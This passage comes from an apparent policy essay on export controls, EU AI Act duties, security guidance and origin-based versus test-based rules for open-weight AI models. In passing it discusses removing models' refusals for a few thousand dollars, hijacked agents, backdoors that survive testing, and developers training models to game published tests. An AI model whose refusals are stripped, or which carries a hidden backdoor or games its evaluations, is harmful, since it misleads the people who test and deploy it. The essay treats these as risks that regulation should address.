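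China may soon restrict some of these models itself. On October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data. It could also restrict exports of models with at least two trillion weights or certain world-leading abilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max have more than two trillion weights, while R1 has about a third of that number. If a developer kept a model just below the size limit, officials could still restrict it because of its abilities.

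The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If the final rules keep this distinction, foreigners who want the most advanced Chinese models may have to use the developers' own services. A company that avoids sending data to China by running the weights itself would then have to stay on an older model, switch to another developer's model or accept the data risks of a hosted service.

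The proposal might also reduce misuse. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the proposal would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding vulnerabilities. If Beijing applied these rules to open weights, it could stop a dangerous model from being published, whereas American trade measures mostly act after publication. A criminal could still use the developer's own service, but the developer could close his account.

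Customers can lose access to American services too. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department told Anthropic on June 12, 2026, that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for customers worldwide. A French company that had built its products on Fable 5 would have lost the model without warning. Neither the US nor the Chinese government could have switched off a copy of R1 running on the company's own server.

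That independence exists because published models cannot be recalled, which also makes open weights hard to control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) lists this as a risk because people can also remove the models' safeguards. A government that restricts open weights to prevent misuse therefore leaves its companies more dependent on hosted-service providers.

The House committees propose supporting American open-weight developers in response to dependence on China. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that the two chairmen asked the administration to give these developers access to federal computing resources and to have agencies use their products. A bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US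 edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

A cheap, capable American model would give companies like DoorDash an alternative to Chinese models, and companies worried about a backdoor planted on Beijing's orders would have good reason to choose it. It would not protect banks from criminals, who could remove its refusals as cheaply as those of Z.ai's models.

### European duties that apply to every developer

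The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to keep technical documents, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers that release weights under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk". The exemption deprives companies that build on these models of documents that could help them assess the weights.

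Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek's published figures allow an estimate for V3, the model from which it made R1. Training takes roughly six operations for each active weight and each piece of text. V3 uses 37 billion of its weights at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion pieces of text:

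6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴.

This is about a third of the threshold, and the additional training for R1 probably took much less. The strictest duties would therefore not apply to R1 unless the European Commission decided that the model's abilities justified them. But the amount of computing used in training is a poor indicator of how easily someone can jailbreak or hijack a model.

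A company that changes someone else's model can also take on a developer's duties. Under guidelines the Commission published in 2025, it generally counts as a developer if its changes used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Cursor says it put about three times as much computing into Composer 2 as went into the base model, so it would probably have these duties in Europe, but only for the changes it made.

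Perplexity almost certainly removed R1's censorship with far less than a third of the computing used to train R1. Removing a model's refusals for $4,400 would also fall far below that limit. Both changes greatly affect how a model behaves, so the amount of computing is a poor way to decide which changes need testing. A better rule would also depend on whether a company had deliberately altered a model's refusals, political answers or use of tools.

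From August 2026, the Act lets the Commission fine developers and order them to withdraw a model from the market. A withdrawal could end a hosted service in Europe, but would not delete copies people had already downloaded.

### Advice for companies that run the models

Cyber security agencies also publish advice that applies to models from any country. In April 2024, the NSA and its American, British, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand partners issued *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. They advise organisations to inspect an imported model in a separate, secure environment before using it, then run it in an isolated container or virtual machine behind a firewall that permits only approved connections. The joint supply-chain guidance of March 2026 also recommends the safe file formats and hashes described earlier.

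These steps protect against malicious code and limit what a hijacked agent can send out, whether it is based on R1 or Llama. They can't correct a slanted answer or find a rare backdoor. They are also voluntary, so they mostly help companies that already have staff to read the guidance. A government could make them compulsory for high-risk uses, such as agents that control electricity supplies, without requiring small businesses to build secure laboratories.

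### Judging models by origin or by tests

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that banning open models is a terrible idea, but that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks, wherever they are based. Such a rule costs more to run than a list of banned countries because someone has to design and update the tests. But the cost per company could be low for open weights, since everyone downloads the same file. If 1,000 companies split the cost of a thorough $500,000 test, each pays $500. Each can check the file's hash to confirm it is the version that passed. A hosted service needs new tests whenever the operator changes the model, and every company still has to test its own agents.

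People can evade both kinds of rule. A supplier can rename a Chinese model, retrain it or train another model on its answers. The more it does so, the harder it is to say whether the product is still Chinese. Developers can also train models to do well on published tests. Testers can make this harder by keeping some tests secret and writing new attacks for each model, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

Officials can apply a rule based on origin quickly because they need evidence only about who made the model and who controls that company. But without evidence about the model itself, they may exclude a safe model and approve a dangerous one. A rule based on tests requires a measured failure, such as the hijacking rates that CAISI recorded for DeepSeek's older models. It also gives Z.ai a reason to keep improving its models, which a ban on all Chinese models does not.

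Backdoors are the best argument for considering a model's origin, because a model can pass every test and still have one. An American electricity company could therefore reasonably refuse to let a Chinese model write its control software, even if the model had passed every test. It would have much less reason to reject the model for sorting photographs of damaged poles.
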